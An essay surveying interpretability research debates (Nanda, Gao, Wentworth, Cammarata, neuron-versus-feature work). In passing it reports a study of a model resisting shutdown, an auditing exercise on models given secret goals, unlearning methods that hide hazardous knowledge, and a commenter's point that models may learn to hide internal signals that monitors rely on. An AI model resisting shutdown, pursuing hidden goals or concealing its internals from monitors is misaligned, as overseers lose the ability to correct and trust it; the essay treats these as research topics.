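Nanda's team asks researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that tracks progress towards it and can be measured on today's models. If the North Star is finding hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to give a model a secret goal and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it. The team warns that proxies can be poor. In one such exercise, the researchers had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so a good text search could largely solve the task.

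Some conceptual work can meet this standard, since a proxy task can be any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation. Google DeepMind lists whether models have goals, beliefs and intentions as a question worth exploring. In its shutdown study, the team distinguished a drive to survive from a misunderstanding of instructions, and correctly predicted which change to the prompt would end the resistance. The "mine" and "yours" labels for Othello would also meet the standard, because researchers used them to predict how to change the network's moves.

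Other parts of the advice fit deconfusion less well. Google DeepMind's team holds work on toy models to a higher standard, because such work may uncover quirks that do not carry over to advanced systems. Othello-GPT and the network that formed a fractal of belief states were both toy models. The team also recommends checking after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, whether open-ended exploration has produced anything that an objective task can confirm. The work that led to *The Assistant Axis* began with the vague question of what the Assistant is, and the researchers spent a month or two on it without a definite goal. Lindsey, whose team supported that project, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That may be true, but it would leave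 exploratory work on concepts to very few people.

Richard Ngo objected more broadly in the comments. As in 2023, he argued that researchers cannot foresee what new science will be good for, this time citing Newton and Darwin. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that would let people know in advance whether an alignment method would work. Rohin Shah replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from less ambitious improvements, and that he expected these to reduce AI risk substantially. Ngo thought this approach depended on luck.

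Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, since people forget most of the curious researchers who found nothing. Another commenter added that curiosity about deep truths had driven AI progress for decades and so helped create the danger, a concern similar to Soares's reason for secrecy in 2018. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Shah is about how hard alignment is. Someone who expects modest improvements to be enough has less need for clearer concepts.

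### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published his defence, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after Nanda's post. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state, and the programmer suddenly notices several false assumptions she did not know she was making. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and he argues that people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

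Gao comes closest to deconfusion in his comparison with a debugger. He concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. For instance, they can replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and check whether the model still performs well. All existing methods score zero on the strictest tests so far, so researchers use weaker tests for now.

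As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour of a language model. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Gao thinks the method could probably be extended to existing models.

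One commenter thought full understanding was impossible because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network undermined the answer. The commenter asked how Gao's programme differed from the pragmatic one if he would settle for good but incomplete evidence. Another commenter suggested in response that developers who rely on a signal from inside a model create pressure for the model to hide it, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade, though nobody has shown that it would be.

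### Scores and explanations can both mislead

A model can do well on a proxy task without having the property people care about. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. After this training, models do worse on questions about the subject. But when Shone and Dunlap examined individual neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A researcher who used the test questions as a proxy task would have counted these methods as successes. Google DeepMind warns about such failures, but here looking inside the model helped explain what had gone wrong.

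Judging interpretability by the same scores as other methods is also risky. Methods that use a model's internals often take more work than changing a prompt. If researchers keep these methods only when they score better, they may abandon work that was teaching them something about the model, including that one of their concepts was wrong.

But explanations need testing too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. If someone tests 1,000 meaningless signals and accepts a 5% chance of error on each, about 50 will look real. Méloux and colleagues point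 to reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. A method that finds goals in a random network has not clarified what a goal is, so for disputed concepts like this one there is good reason to accept part of Nanda's argument.

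The best recent example of an unclear concept becoming testable came from work aimed at understanding. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart to the information that people have conscious access to. They started from what people can do with such information: put it into words, deliberately call it to mind, reason with it step by step and apply it flexibly to new tasks. With a new method for finding concepts that a model is ready to verbalize, they identified a set of internal representations that play these roles, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They took no position on whether models have experiences. As with "world model", several separately testable properties replaced a vague term. The properties came from the study of human minds, and inspection showed that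 the concept applies to something in these networks.

### Wentworth's two routes

According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth wanted to resolve the main confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to read an AI system's internal concepts, and then point the system's search at a suitable concept. He described two routes to a theory of natural abstraction.

One route starts from physical systems. In a box of gas, each collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of the molecules' velocities. Suppose the error starts at one part in 10²⁰ and grows tenfold with every collision. After 20 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air, the observer knows nothing useful about the individual velocities. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume then help to predict the gas. This is true for a person and for a superintelligence, so the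 abstraction depends on the gas and not on the observer. Natural latents, which came out of this route, help to identify which quantities matter at a distance. They reveal much less about the laws connecting those quantities, or about why people describe so many systems with diagrams of boxes and lines.

The other route is to train networks of several designs on data such as images and video, work out how each one represents the physical world, and look for what those representations have in common. Ideally, researchers would find general rules for how structure in the world ends up inside a network, without having to know that structure beforehand. This would avoid the circularity problem, since nobody would need a definition of "agent" before looking for one. Wentworth understands this route less well than the first and calls it "much more wide open". He adds that most work called interpretability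 is not particularly relevant to it.

That is far from his 2022 forecast that theorists and interpretability researchers might soon converge. Nanda's team was moving further from his programme, and the mathematics theorists were supposed to contribute was still incomplete.

Several readers doubted that he was close to a theory. One thought his progress was slow by his own estimates and accused him of jumping from a few examples to the most general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon had warned against. For instance, this reader thought natural latents lumped together a particular tree and the category "tree". Another compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. These readers doubted how much the theorems would explain, rather than whether they were correct.

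Two other comments are relevant to whether abstractions come from the world. One reader suggested that people like diagrams because human minds can follow only a few causes at a time. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, although a computer simulation can produce the answer. If this is right, the diagrams reflect human limits. Another reader pointed out that networks learn in small steps. Training time grows exponentially with the number of parts that must all be in place before any of them is useful, so a 1,000-part solution takes far longer to learn all at once than in useful pieces of at most 50 parts. Two networks trained on the same world might therefore learn different concepts because each could reach different ones in small steps.

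A few others also still study such concepts theoretically. Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair, describes its work as agent foundations and studies optimization and agents mathematically. Ngo is developing a theory of what he calls coalitional agency, and he named agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. He thought many of the older theorists had given up but at least knew what they had given up on. He worried that younger researchers would abandon the attempt to understand intelligence without ever learning that it was possible to try.

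### What is a feature?

Interpretability researchers also have an unclear concept of their own, the feature. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues treated how to divide a network into meaningful parts as one of the field's main open problems. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, neurons are the wrong units, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to recover the right ones.

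In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread evidence he had helped to produce. In 2019, he and Olah had found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recombined it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does so. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When he retrained the classifier at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the design, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

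In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and finds that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Models and tools have improved since then, but the percentages also depend on what counts as one job. One neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a mixture, while someone who had watched it develop might not. Cammarata acknowledges this dependence but thinks it matters little for interpretability. That seems too relaxed, since the 90% figure has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as one job.

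Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. Describing the neuron only by what activates it had made a simple part of the network look complicated, as the labels "black" and "white" did in Othello. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The test covers only what a neuron contributes at one moment, so a neuron could pass it and still do different jobs on different occasions.

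Clear neurons would not necessarily make a model easy to understand. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed:

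| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The share falls with model size, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number rises about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had one clear function, nobody could follow 286,000 of them to explain one token. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

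testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, went back to the reasons that Elhage and colleagues gave for mechanistic interpretability in 2021. One was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description of a neuron that fits ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where such behaviour would appear.

Someone who shares Nanda's outlook could set the definition aside and use whichever unit works. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. These results help people choose a tool, but a unit can be useful without being the one the network computes with.

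In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he expects researchers to need a range of tools rather than a single answer. He expects them to use neurons as units in some parts of a network, a different method for attention heads, and features that span several dimensions elsewhere. In a vision model, for example, one part of the "rabbit" space corresponds to ears and another to the face.
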